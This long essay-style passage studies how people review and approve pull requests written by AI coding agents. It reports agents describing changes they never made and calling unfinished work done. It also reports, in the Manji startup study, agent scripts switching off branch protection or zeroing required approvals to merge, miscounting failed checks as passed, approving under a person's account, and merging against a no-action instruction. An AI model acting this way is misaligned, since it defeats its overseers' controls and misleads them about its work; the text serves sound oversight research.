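
When the work is finished, the reviewer usually receives a description of it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. A program scored how well each description fitted the diff:

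$$
s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t
$$

The first part, $s_s$, measures how well the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second, $s_f$, measures whether the diff contains the kinds of file the description mentions, so a claim about new tests lowers the score if no test file changed. The third, $s_t$, measures how well the wording suits the type of task. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, with strong agreement, and used the labels to set a threshold of 0.61. The program marked pull requests that scored below this threshold as clearly inconsistent.

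It marked 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. On the hand-labelled set, 74.2% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 54.8% of the clear mismatches. Adjusting for both error rates gives:

$$
\frac{406}{23{,}247} \times \frac{0.742}{0.548} \approx 2.4\%
$$

This correction is rough because the labelled set was not a simple random sample. The count also leaves out partial mismatches, which the researchers treated as consistent here.

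To classify the problems, they examined 432 pull requests with partial or complete mismatches. The three most common of their eight types correspond roughly to results of a conformance check:

| Type of mismatch | Share | Nearest result in a conformance check |
|---|---|---|
| The description claims changes that the agent didn't make | 45.4% | undone work |
| The description omits significant changes | 22.0% | undeclared changes |
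| The description is generic or unfinished | 18.8% | no entries precise enough to check |

Comparing files would find only some of these mismatches. If a description says that export/csv.py now rejects invoices belonging to other customers, the comparison passes whether or not the agent wrote that rule.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the clearly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The inconsistent ones they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both associations remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent.

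Bad descriptions did not necessarily cause the rejections. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Some of these pull requests were probably unfinished jobs that nobody could have merged, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The difference in merge time was large for OpenAI Codex, while Copilot's few inconsistent pull requests that were merged took less time than its others, though not significantly. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how much work reviewers did.

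### Why similar wording is a weaker test

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached what looks like a more reassuring result. They compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, drawing on the same collection of data. A model called CodeBERT turned each description and each diff into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The closeness of the two embeddings, **d** and **c**, is their cosine similarity:

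$$
\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert}
$$

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The averages were 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people, even though the descriptions and diffs shared few words.

The study included only merged pull requests, but maintainers had rejected most of the clear mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. It also didn't report scores for descriptions paired with unrelated diffs. Two random texts about software might score nearly as well, so without that comparison we can't tell whether 0.936 is high.

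Even a well-calibrated similarity score would mainly show that two texts concern the same subject. Suppose the invoice agent writes "Customers can export only their own invoices". That description is true if the diff adds a line that checks who owns the invoice, but false if the diff deletes that line. Ogenrwot and Businge removed the plus and minus signs that distinguish added lines from deleted ones before computing the scores, so the two diffs would become the same text and receive the same score.

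Gong and colleagues tested whether an embedding model could detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags on the hand-labelled set were correct. Their simpler program did better because it looked for specific contradictions, such as a claim about tests when the diff contained no test file.

A description is more useful when someone can check each of its claims. A program can list the changed files directly from the diff, and the agent can cite a test for each claim about behaviour. Stated reasons are harder to check, but tests can sometimes help. If the agent says that the export needed the edit to auth/session.py, the automated stage can undo that edit and run the tests again. If they still pass, either the reason is wrong or no test covers it, and the human reviewer should ask the agent's user which it is.

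## What can a person judge from the plan and the result?

The automated stage leaves a person with five questions that no lookup in the repository can answer. Is this the right problem? Is the approach acceptable? What is missing? Who bears the risk if something goes wrong? Does the working result serve its purpose? For the invoice export, a reviewer could look for answers in these places:

| Question | Evidence for plan review | Evidence for outcome review |
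|---|---|---|
| Is this the right problem? | the original request, and a talk with the customers behind it | whether those customers can now do the job they described |
| Is the approach acceptable? | the planned files and steps, and the alternatives the agent rejected | how the export copes with a customer who has thousands of invoices |
| What is missing? | a list of situations that the reviewer wrote without looking at the plan | attempts to do things that the system should refuse |
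| Who bears the risk? | who would suffer from a failure, and who has agreed to answer for it | whether somebody can switch the feature off quickly |
| Does the result serve its purpose? | very little, since there is no result yet | the downloaded file, opened in the customers' own software |

A person reviewing the plan also needs the original request, because a plan can be internally consistent even if it misreads the request. To judge the result, they need a running version with realistic data, since a screenshot of a download button doesn't show whether the button works.

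A working result can also hide a poor approach. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gave the example of asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may hard-code the stop at T into the route, when good code would take the length of the stop as a parameter. The program would give the right answer for the requested trip, so someone testing it might see nothing wrong.

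The question about risk covers both who a failure would hurt and who answers for the change, because the people who approve a change are rarely the ones its failure would hurt. In the invoice example, a leak would hurt customers. Reviewers seem to care more about who answers for a change when an AI system wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Unclear ownership was a common reason to pause a review for 14.6% of them when the pull request was written by a person and for 29.3% when it was generated mainly by AI. The share who wanted an explicit statement along the lines of "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% to 33.9%. Demand for a named maintenance owner hardly changed,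 so reviewers seem to want more than a name.

### Finding the rule that nobody wrote down

Fault B is the missing rule that customers may export only their own invoices. A reviewer won't find it by asking whether this is the right problem, because customers do want the export, or by asking about the approach, because routes/invoices.py is a reasonable place for the code. The third question can expose the fault, but only if it is specific. A reviewer can easily answer no to "Is anything missing?", but to answer "Whose invoices can this person download, and whose must the system refuse?" they have to think about people the plan doesn't mention.

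The reviewer can list who might ask for an invoice: the customer it belongs to, another customer, somebody who hasn't logged in, the customer's accountant, or a member of the company's staff. For each one, the reviewer decides whether the system should provide the file. The plan covers the customer the invoice belongs to, but not another customer who asks for it. Neither the agent nor the requester had considered whether the accountant should get the file, and only the company can decide that.

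A careful reader may still miss the rule. The best evidence on this comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, an experiment on a similar task. In it, 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a condition that a language model had written about the function's output, and judged whether the condition was right. They recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident about both kinds, and programming experience didn't predict who did better.

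Some of the conditions had a plain-English comment, and some of these comments were incomplete. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, one comment included the fact that the output is sorted but left out that each element appears only once. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). A fluent but incomplete summary seems to make people feel that they have understood.

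These participants could compare the comment with the whole condition. Someone reading the invoice plan has no fuller text to compare it with, so the omission is probably harder to notice. However, the experiment used small programming puzzles, and judging a formal condition is a different skill from judging a plan for a product one knows well.

A follow-up with ten more programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, suggests why reviewers miss omissions. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged a condition to be wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the condition was wrong and used the example to confirm it. A reviewer who finds nothing odd in the invoice plan may therefore never imagine a customer asking for somebody else's invoice. Writing the list of people before opening the plan avoids this, because the reviewer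 then looks for counterexamples whether or not the plan seems suspicious. This takes only a few minutes and would be worth testing.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 respondents explained why AI-generated changes are harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 40.5%, was missing project context, including business rules and constraints that nobody has documented. The ownership rule is one such constraint. An engineer new to the company might overlook it, while someone who answers customers' complaints would probably think of it immediately.

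Outcome review offers a second chance to catch Fault B, but the reviewer needs a second test account to do it. From that account, the reviewer requests the first account's invoice, for example by changing the invoice number in the web address. If the file arrives, the code is missing the rule that users can download only their own invoices. Logging in and downloading one's own invoices doesn't reveal the fault, because that works correctly even when the rule is missing. Someone who reviews both the plan and the result without a checklist is likely to overlook the rule twice for the same reason.

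After somebody finds the omission, the reviewer adds the missing rule to the plan, along with a test in which one customer requests another's invoice and the system refuses. The automated stage can then take over most of the checking by running that test on every change.

### Is it worth reviewing a plan before there is any code?

A plan written before implementation is partly guesswork. The agent hasn't yet found out that the database is too slow for large exports, and the reviewer has to approve an untested design. One could argue that people should save their attention for the result, which they can observe. Coding agents strengthen this argument, because if an agent can build the export in a few minutes, the company can look at the result and discard it if it is wrong.

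The usual reply is that a wrong direction is easy to correct while it exists only as text. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said it was better to settle the design first than to change the code later. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes another who reviews the plan, particularly when the request was vague, before the agent "does a ton of work" and uses many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

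Agents make code easy to produce, which weakens this reply as far as writing is concerned, but someone still has to understand each attempt well enough to reject it. Developers in the interviews said they felt obliged to reread the whole change every time the agent fixed something, because it might have altered other parts. One of them spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size in code that an agent had written. If the company discovers only after the second or third attempt that the direction is wrong, someone has already had to review several versions.

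Also, only part of a plan is speculative, contrary to the objection. File names and the order of work are predictions, but the rule about whose invoices a customer may export is a decision, and nothing the agent finds in the code will make it wrong. A sensible reviewer spends most of the plan review on the goal, the rules, and the exclusions, and little of it on details the agent is likely to revise.

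The objection is right about throwaway work, but not about changes that people can't easily undo, such as deleting a column of customer data, because a bad outcome then comes too late to be useful feedback. Several developers in the interviews let agents build prototypes with little supervision, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" if he only needed a demonstration. Most changes fall between these cases. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they don't always know in advance how much guidance an agent needs, or when writing that guidance has become more work than doing the task themselves.

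### What doing both adds

Plan review may make outcome review easier, because the reviewer already knows what the change is supposed to look like. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* says that code which began as his own specification takes much less effort to review. This is one person's impression, and someone who only approves an agent's plan may gain less than someone who wrote the specification.

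No published trial seems to have compared plan review with code review directly, by giving similar developers the same changes and counting the faults they find with each method. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, which used everyday tasks and analysed results from 248 people who worked online with a GPT-3.5 assistant. The assistant drew up a plan for each of six tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws.

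The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plans, one could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly, with separate figures for two revealing tasks.

| What participants could do | All six tasks | Two currency trades (flawed plan) | Trip to Japan (sound plan) |
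|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| Check the actions | 53% | 0% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 22% |

In the currency task, the plan put two trades in one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Only people who could edit the plan could prevent this. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking its actions helped and editing the plan didn't. Editing the plan and checking the actions caught different mistakes, which is the best argument for doing both.

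The averages are much less encouraging. The group that could do both had the highest success rate, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Being involved in both stages was also more mentally taxing. Participants made some good plans worse. On the alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, the success rate was 95% for people who could do neither and 75% for those who could only edit the plan.

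Participants were also poor at spotting bad plans. In the groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. Across all six tasks, participants were right about whether to trust a plan about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible.

The participants were members of the public using an old model on tasks they hadn't chosen. A software team reviewing a plan for its own product should do better. Participants also checked the actions as they happened, whereas outcome reviewers look at a finished result. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that having a person review a plan is enough to improve it.

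Some workflows use AI systems for both reviews. *Adversarial Review* (2026) requires a full review of the plan before any code is written and a separate full review of the code before it is committed. The reviewing agents don't remember earlier rounds, so they need the full context each time. The plan review might catch contradictions and impossible steps before a person reads the plan, but the agents can't determine whether the company should let accountants download their clients' invoices.

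### How developers oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The interviewer asked what they did before, during, and after an agent's run, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. A sample like this can show which habits exist among experienced users, but not how common they are.

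The researchers found four kinds of oversight in the interviews. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They occasionally watched it work, though most did little of this, perhaps because the pieces were so small. Afterwards, they reviewed what it had produced. Most of the discussion was about this last step, and the researchers found four shortcuts that developers used for it.

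The first shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer said "I just look at the plan", raised any objections to it, and didn't care what the agent did in between. Reviewers in two-stage verification also have to trust the plan, but these developers mostly had nothing to support that trust, and measurements show that agents often skip planned steps. A conformance check would justify relying on the plan only for which files the agent changed.

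The second shortcut was to accept passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The third was to skim the file names, summaries, and the agent's stated reasons, and look more closely only if something seemed odd. One developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check whether the main parts were connected properly. Skimming is unlikely to reveal a missing rule, though it may reveal an unexpected file like auth/session.py.

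The fourth was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know enough about to judge. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a reader without the necessary knowledge can read a whole diff and still miss what is wrong with it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily share a misunderstanding.

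One developer avoided shortcuts in serious projects, reading and approving every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts others took as a way of coping with more output than a person can absorb, not as laziness, and they leave open which ones are safe.

The survey by Wu and colleagues is larger and more recent. Of its 203 respondents, 63% said they reviewed agents' code by comparing the output with the requirements, 56% by inspecting diffs, and 53% by trying to understand the approach behind the changes. Only 38% relied on automated tests or continuous integration, and 21% on another developer. The most common method in this group, comparing the output with the requirements, was already close to outcome review.

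Of the 202 people who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. This helps explain the appeal of reading a plan instead, but it doesn't show that plan review finds the same faults. Half of the respondents said they sometimes accepted code that they only partly understood, since a rewrite would have cost too much time. And 46% were worried that they might have to answer for code they couldn't fully follow or no longer saw as their own.

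Respondents were also least willing to give their agents independence in planning. Only 34% gave them a lot, compared with 53% for testing. Respondents who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for were more likely to want it to check with them before departing from the plan (59%, compared with 34% of the others). The respondents volunteered for the survey and described their own habits, so the figures may make those habits look better than they are.

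### Trusting a green check

Most code-hosting sites show a green mark beside a change that has passed its automated checks. The mark is useful if the reviewer remembers what the checks covered, but dangerous if the reviewer takes it as evidence about something the checks didn't cover. For example, Fault B gets a green mark, and a reviewer who takes this to mean that the export is safe skips the only step that could have found the leak.

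The developers in the 2025 interviews knew that this shortcut depended on the quality of the tests. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the designers wanted. That would be hard, because the tests would have to include the rules that everyone thinks too obvious to mention.

People say they are more cautious about tests when AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues found that the same respondents gave very different answers about AI-written and human-written pull requests.

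| Answer | Written by people | Generated mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Enough to approve" usually means that I have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| "Enough to approve" usually means that tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

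Respondents also ran or inspected tests more often for AI-generated changes (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for other changes). Tests can help a reviewer investigate a change even if they aren't a good enough reason to accept it. The reviewer in the invoice example could use the agent's tests to see how the export works, then try a request that none of them covers. When asked where their time went, respondents ranked running the code considerably higher for AI-generated changes and reading the description lower, so they seem to prefer seeing a result to reading about it.

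People may not review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as written by a person or an AI system. The label made no statistically detectable difference, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. A general distrust of AI may therefore give little protection when a change is long and has passed the automated checks.

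Reviewers miss flaws partly because they rush. In the experiment with 86 programmers, people who correctly rejected a bad condition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. A passing automated check gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop early. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

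Teams could replace the mark with a short statement of what the checks covered, which would be harder to misread. For the invoice export, they might report that the four declared files match, that the tests downloaded a customer's own invoices, and that no test requested anybody else's. A program could produce the first two points from its records, but it could produce the third only if somebody had already told it that the case matters. The reviewer therefore has to write down the cases that worry them before looking at the results, and then check whether any test covers them.

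## How can an approval be tied to the exact change that is merged?

A reviewer can judge a plan and its result correctly and still authorise something else, because the approval applies to what the reviewer saw and the merge comes later. Suppose the invoice agent has repaired Faults A, B and C, and the reviewer approves the export at noon. Before the merge at three o'clock, any of these could happen:

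- The agent tidies up export/csv.py in one more commit and brings back the rounding error.
- The agent adds "accountants may download their clients' invoices" to the plan, which still carries the noon approval.
- A colleague merges a change that stores prices in tenths of a cent. The invoice diff is the same as before, but every exported amount would now be ten times too large.
- The merge goes ahead on a green mark from eleven o'clock, before the agent's last repair.

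A late commit can also be an attack. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that someone could wait for approval and then add dangerous code just before the merge.

### The binding rule

The remedy is to make the plan version, the base commit, the diff and the check results all refer to the revision that enters the main version. A change to any one of them voids the approval. Let *p* be the version of the plan, *b* the base commit, and *h* the last commit of the change, known as its head. With *a* for the moment of approval and *m* for the merge, the rule is:

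$$
\text{may merge} \iff (p_a, b_a, h_a) = (p_m, b_m, h_m) \;\land\; \text{every required check passed on } h_m
$$

Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so *b* and *h* together determine the exact diff. If a person approves the plan before any code exists, that approval can record only *p* and *b*. The agent can then start work, but a second approval, given at the outcome review, must record everything.

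GitHub can enforce much of this rule, but a team has to turn several parts on. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub can record the diff at approval and dismiss the approval if the diff changes. A "strict" check requires the branch to include the latest version of main before it merges. With a "loose" check, the invoice export could merge based on tests that ran against the old way of storing prices. A merge queue tests each change on top of the latest version of main and any changes ahead of it in the queue.

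Some gaps in these protections lasted until 2023, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). A user could build the merge on their own machine and add unreviewed edits to it. GitHub also combined approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a pull request could merge without enough approvals of its own.

Other gaps depend on the settings. A skipped check counts as satisfied. Anyone with write access, which may include an agent, can report a check's result unless the team specifies which app must report it. Administrators are exempt from the rules by default.

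GitHub also compares only the diff, so if the plan is in the pull request's description, an agent can edit it without invalidating the approval. Keeping the plan in the repository, as Anthropic does with plan.md, fixes this because amending the plan then changes the diff.

### Saved plans for infrastructure

Engineers who manage cloud systems already have tools that apply an approved plan exactly. Terraform reads text files that describe the servers, databases and networks a company wants, compares them with what exists, and lists the operations that would make the two match. An engineer can save this list as a plan file, inspect it and then apply it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform performs the operations in the saved plan and accepts no further planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions.

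Terraform rejects a plan based on an outdated record of the infrastructure. The record has an identifier, called the lineage, and a serial number that rises with each new version. A reply in kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that both values in the plan must match the current ones. For CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent, AWS's *Execute a change set for a CloudFormation stack* notes that applying one prepared set of changes deletes the others because they no longer fit the updated system.

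Terraform also requires any value stated in the plan to be identical in the result, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*. Values that can't be predicted, such as an address that the cloud provider will assign, appear in the plan as unknown and may become anything of the right type. However, according to HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors*, plug-ins built with an older toolkit can break these rules and cause only a warning in a log that most users don't have switched on.

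Code generation has no such guarantee because a code plan leaves nearly everything important unknown. The invoice plan fixes the file name export/csv.py but not the file's contents. An agent given the same plan twice will probably write two different files that both conform to it. The closest equivalent of a saved Terraform plan is the finished diff, which produces the same files every time Git applies it to its base commit. The approval therefore has to name the diff, even if the reviewer read only the plan. Narrow changes can come closer to Terraform's guarantee, for example when an agent proposes a single configuration value and a conventional program writes it into the file.

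Terraform ties an approval to the content of a plan but not to a person. HashiCorp states that passing a saved plan to `terraform apply` counts as approving it, even if the plan deletes resources. An agent that can run that command can therefore approve the plan.

### Approvals that work only once

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe EffectMatch, a system that ties approvals to their results when agents change databases and online services. In their example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". On a database that can hold changes before saving them, EffectMatch works as follows:

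1. The application lists the permitted changes in a manifest, and a user or a company policy confirms it.
2. EffectMatch ties the confirmed manifest to its source, the current state of the task, the plan revision, an expiry time and one particular execution. If somebody blocks the vendor after the approval, the state no longer matches and the approval lapses.
3. Before the first change, it marks the approval as used. The approval stays used even if the system crashes, so a retry can't pay the invoice twice.
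4. It makes the change in a form that the database can still undo, and records every write, including those that the database triggers automatically.
5. If the recorded changes match the manifest, it issues a permit for that exact result, repeats the main checks and saves the result. Otherwise it undoes everything.

With *A* for the approved changes and *E* for the changes that occurred, step 5 requires:

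$$
\text{Complete}(E) \land E = A
$$

Completeness matters because an unobserved change could make a wrong result look right. If the database also inserted a notification that nobody had approved, *E* would contain an extra change, and EffectMatch would undo both changes.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each prevented. Without the one-use rule, a repeated approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. Without the link between permit and result, a permit for "paid" let through an invoice marked "cancelled", also in all 20 runs. The full system blocked all of these attempts. On twelve business tasks, it saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 incorrect ones.

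The researchers planted these faults and could work out each task's correct result beforehand. A plan for new code can't state its result so exactly, so *E* = *A* doesn't carry over. The other safeguards do carry over. An approval can be valid for only one state of the repository and one merge, and can name the exact commit that passed the checks. Zhang and colleagues also insist that the manifest come from the application, because a manifest written by the agent would provide no independent check on the agent. For outside services that can't hold a change back, EffectMatch may detect a mismatch only after the change has been made.

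### The core gate property at a startup

*Who Approved This?* gives the most detailed evidence about approvals in a real project. Its author, Adam Manji, is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how it protects clients' data, and needed to show who had approved each change and whether the tests had passed first.

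Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository in the twelve weeks to 16 October 2026. He linked 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 had explicit markers. He included the other 428 because they came from his own account, and his agents had opened nearly all the pull requests from that account. He compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which went back to 14 September.

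For each merge, he tested what he calls the core gate property, which requires an approval and a passing check on the exact revision merged, both before the merge. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Take the pull request's author, its head commit *h* and the time of the merge, *t*.
2. Collect the approvals that other accounts submitted before *t*. Leave out any that GitHub dismissed or that the reviewer later replaced.
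3. Confirm that at least one of these approvals names *h*.
4. Collect every run of the required check on *h* that started before *t*. If there are none, the property fails.
5. Take the run that started last, and confirm that it succeeded and finished before *t*.

With *A* for the approvals left after step 2 and *r* for the run in step 5, the property is:

$$
\text{core gate} \iff \big(\exists a \in A:\ \text{commit}(a) = h\big) \land \text{result}(r) = \text{success} \land \text{end}(r) < t
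$$

The calculation uses GitHub's records but doesn't assume that GitHub enforced the gate, so it can find merges made while the gate was off. It covers only part of the binding rule, because it doesn't test whether the branch was up to date with the main version. It also doesn't involve a plan. The table leaves out 63 automatic updates by a bot.

| Period and destination | Merges | Approval on merged revision | Passing check on merged revision | Both |
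|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main version only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. During the transition, agents temporarily switched off protection for individual merges. One script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Another script recorded four merges as having passed their checks because it read GitHub's combined status instead of the required check. Three had failed, and one had no run from before the merge.

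The six failures in the enforced period came from one command on 14 October. An agent had built a feature as a chain of pull requests, each based on another's branch. With that command, it merged seven of them into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the head of the next pull request, so six merged on approvals of earlier revisions. Their checks started 8 to 11 minutes too late. However, the combined change passed the gate before it entered the main version.

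Dismissing approvals creates extra work. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Only 26 of the dismissals followed new commits on top of the approved one. The rest came from bringing in the latest version of main or rewriting the branch's history. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", which suggests that people may get used to approving without looking. A program could confirm that the diff is unchanged and include that result in the request for a new approval.

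### Whose decision was it?

All 263 merges into the main version from 3 October had the core gate property. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker. For these 57 merges, an agent had helped build the change and another agent session had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looked like an agreement between two people.

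The company had intended agents to work this way. A session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed on the current revision, and approved it through Manji's account. Sometimes Manji had made the decision himself, and sometimes he had left it to the session. GitHub recorded both cases the same way, and he kept no record of his own. The transcripts show that a session issued each command, but not who made the decision. So nobody can establish who decided to approve the 71 merges, and Manji may well have considered some of them himself.

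The other 192 merges relied on approvals from the engineers' accounts, which don't prove that a person read the code either. One engineer had agents read the diff and draft the review, then checked their findings and made the decision. The same engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition". Both merged without the precondition being met, because the gate counts any approval regardless of its text.

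An account identifies the credentials used for an action, but the authority to accept a change belongs to a person. Giving agents their own accounts makes this difference visible but doesn't ensure that a person decides. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot, its AI assistant, can submit approvals that count towards the required number if a team allows it. New commits void these approvals just as they void a person's. Copilot's approval is therefore tied to the right code, but it can satisfy a one-approval rule without any person approving the change.

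Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only people's approvals. On GitHub, an agent that can open a pull request can also review one, so he suggests a code-owners file, which names the people responsible for the code, and a rule that one of them must approve. He also recommends preventing agents' credentials from changing the protection settings, because agent sessions made every such change he found in the transcripts. He advises reviewers to submit any condition as a request for changes, and advises teams to decide which branches the gate covers.

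Written instructions were a poor substitute for such controls. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Most of Manji's recommendations are untested, though, and the agents were still using his account three days after the study ended.

The study covers one company, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. Manji had transcripts only from his own machine. The records are private, so outsiders can't examine them, and no auditor has assessed them. But an outsider could not have matched the approvals with the agents' commands, and the results don't make him look good. The 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies, but any team whose agents approve changes through people's accounts will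 have the same gap in its records.

### A vague reply taken as consent

An AI system can also treat a person's real words as approval for something that person never considered. Abdo and Brom's orchestrator, for example, added four unapproved tasks after a vague reply. It had asked whether to keep a book chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which didn't clearly choose either option, and it went ahead with the replacement.

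The reviewer agent also warned that one task left a decision to the agent that would carry it out. The orchestrator edited the tasks but didn't ask for another review or check with Abdo and Brom, who later objected and had the replacement reversed.

The workflow required approval in words, and the orchestrator could cite some words as approval. But the approved list did not contain the four tasks, so a program comparing the two versions would have found them immediately. The workflow had no rule for amending the list during a round. Abdo and Brom suggest that software should require the user's approval for any task added during the work, though they haven't tested this.

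### What must the record contain?

Each of these failures points to something that the record of an approval needs:

| Entry in the record | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| the exact plan version that the person saw | tasks or permissions added after approval |
| the base commit and the head commit | a late edit, or a colleague's change to how prices are stored |
| each required check, with its revision, result, and start and end times | a green mark from an earlier revision |
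| the question put to the person, and the answer | a vague reply taken as consent |
| the person's identity, confirmed through a login that no agent can use | an agent's approval under a person's name |
| any condition, as an item that blocks the merge | an approval that counts before anyone has met its condition |
| an expiry time and a mark once the approval has served | a second use of the same approval |

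The agent must not be able to write or change these entries. Manji points out that a decision record isn't independent evidence if an agent can write it.

A complete record of this kind would show that a particular person accepted a particular change, but not that they had judged the plan, because people can approve things they haven't read. Better evidence would be something a reviewer could hardly produce without thinking about the plan, such as a list of people who must not receive an invoice, saved before the reviewer opened the plan. The record could also include the result of trying to download another customer's invoice. An agent could draft both, so the reviewer should enter them through their own login, though even that wouldn't show how carefully they thought.

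Manji also recommends that a team define what an approval asserts. According to one engineer, an approval at his company meant that the reviewer had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line. For the invoice export, the reviewer could sign a statement such as "I compared the plan with the customers' request, decided that accountants may not download their clients' invoices, and tried to open another customer's invoice." A careless reviewer could sign that too, but a colleague could check its specific claims.

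## Which changes still need a person to read the code?

A person who reviews the plan and the working result leaves most of the code unread. Some developers think a person should read everything an agent writes, others think people should read only the risky changes, and a third group would let machine review replace human reading. The last two positions differ less than they seem to, because even the best-argued case for machine review keeps people in charge of high-risk changes.

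### The case for reading everything

The other kinds of evidence all have gaps. Agents skip steps in their plans, faulty code can pass its tests, and an outcome review covers only the situations someone tries. A person reading the export code might notice a line that copies every invoice into a log file, which the other checks weren't designed to detect.

Reading code also builds a team's shared understanding of it. A team that knows the export code can repair it quickly and can tell what else a repair might break. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and forum threads in which some developers warned of a growing "cognitive debt" as people stop building the understanding that review used to require. These sources over-represent vocal early adopters, so we can't use them to estimate how much understanding teams have lost.

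The same researchers found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for pull requests by people. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent (the equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%). Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

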